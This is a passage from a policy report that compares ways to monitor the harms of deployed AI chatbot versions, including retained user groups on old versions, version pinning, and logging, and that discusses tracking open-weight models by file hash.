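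The retained-group design keeps a random 1% of users on each old version for a year. With a new version every 60 days, about 6% of users would be spread across six old versions. For a service with 100 million users, each group would have a million people and 100 expected events a year at a background rate of 1 per 10,000 person-years. With complete hospital records, an analyst could detect a relative risk of about 1.3. Users should be free to leave, but the analyst must still count them in their original group, because the people who leave will differ from those who stay. If the old version proves clearly worse, the provider moves the group at once.

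| Harm | Full pinning | High-risk uses only | Retained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt edit triples a chatbot's bad medication advice | Caught | Missed | Caught, if the group keeps the old prompt |
| A hospital tool omits allergies after a model update | Caught | Caught | Probably missed, with too few users |
| Dependence develops over six months on one version | Partly, since users choose their versions | Missed | Caught, with follow-up surveys |
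| All versions cause the same loss of skill | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Main cost | Old versions of every product in service | Logs and slower updates for specialised products | 6% of users on older versions |

The retained group is the best value for a mass-market chatbot because it supplies the random comparison that the other two designs lack. Pinning makes more sense for a hospital tool. Both designs depend on identifiers and logs that contain no text. These cost little compared with running the models, so a provider should start with them for every product.

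### Models that other people run

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so an investigator can test an old version years later. A hash identifies the downloaded file exactly. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) suggests that researchers who study a commercial model also run their tests on an open one, because open models disappear less often.

Nobody counts how much a downloaded model is used. A download may serve one person or a million, and the developer doesn't receive the logs or complaints. The people who run the model can write their own system prompt, leave out the filters or train the model further. Compressing the weights changes their hash even if the model behaves almost the same, so a report that gives a compressed copy's hash is useful only if somebody recorded which model that copy came from.

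Commercial hosts could fill part of the gap by reporting use for each hash. Abraham and Bucknall designed their disclosure triggers for hosted services and left open-weight models to future work. Use of a model on someone's own computer would go uncounted unless the application running it asked the user to share figures. Reports and laboratory tests could still reveal a dangerous open model, but the developer could only publish a warning and a corrected version, because it could not withdraw the copies people already have.
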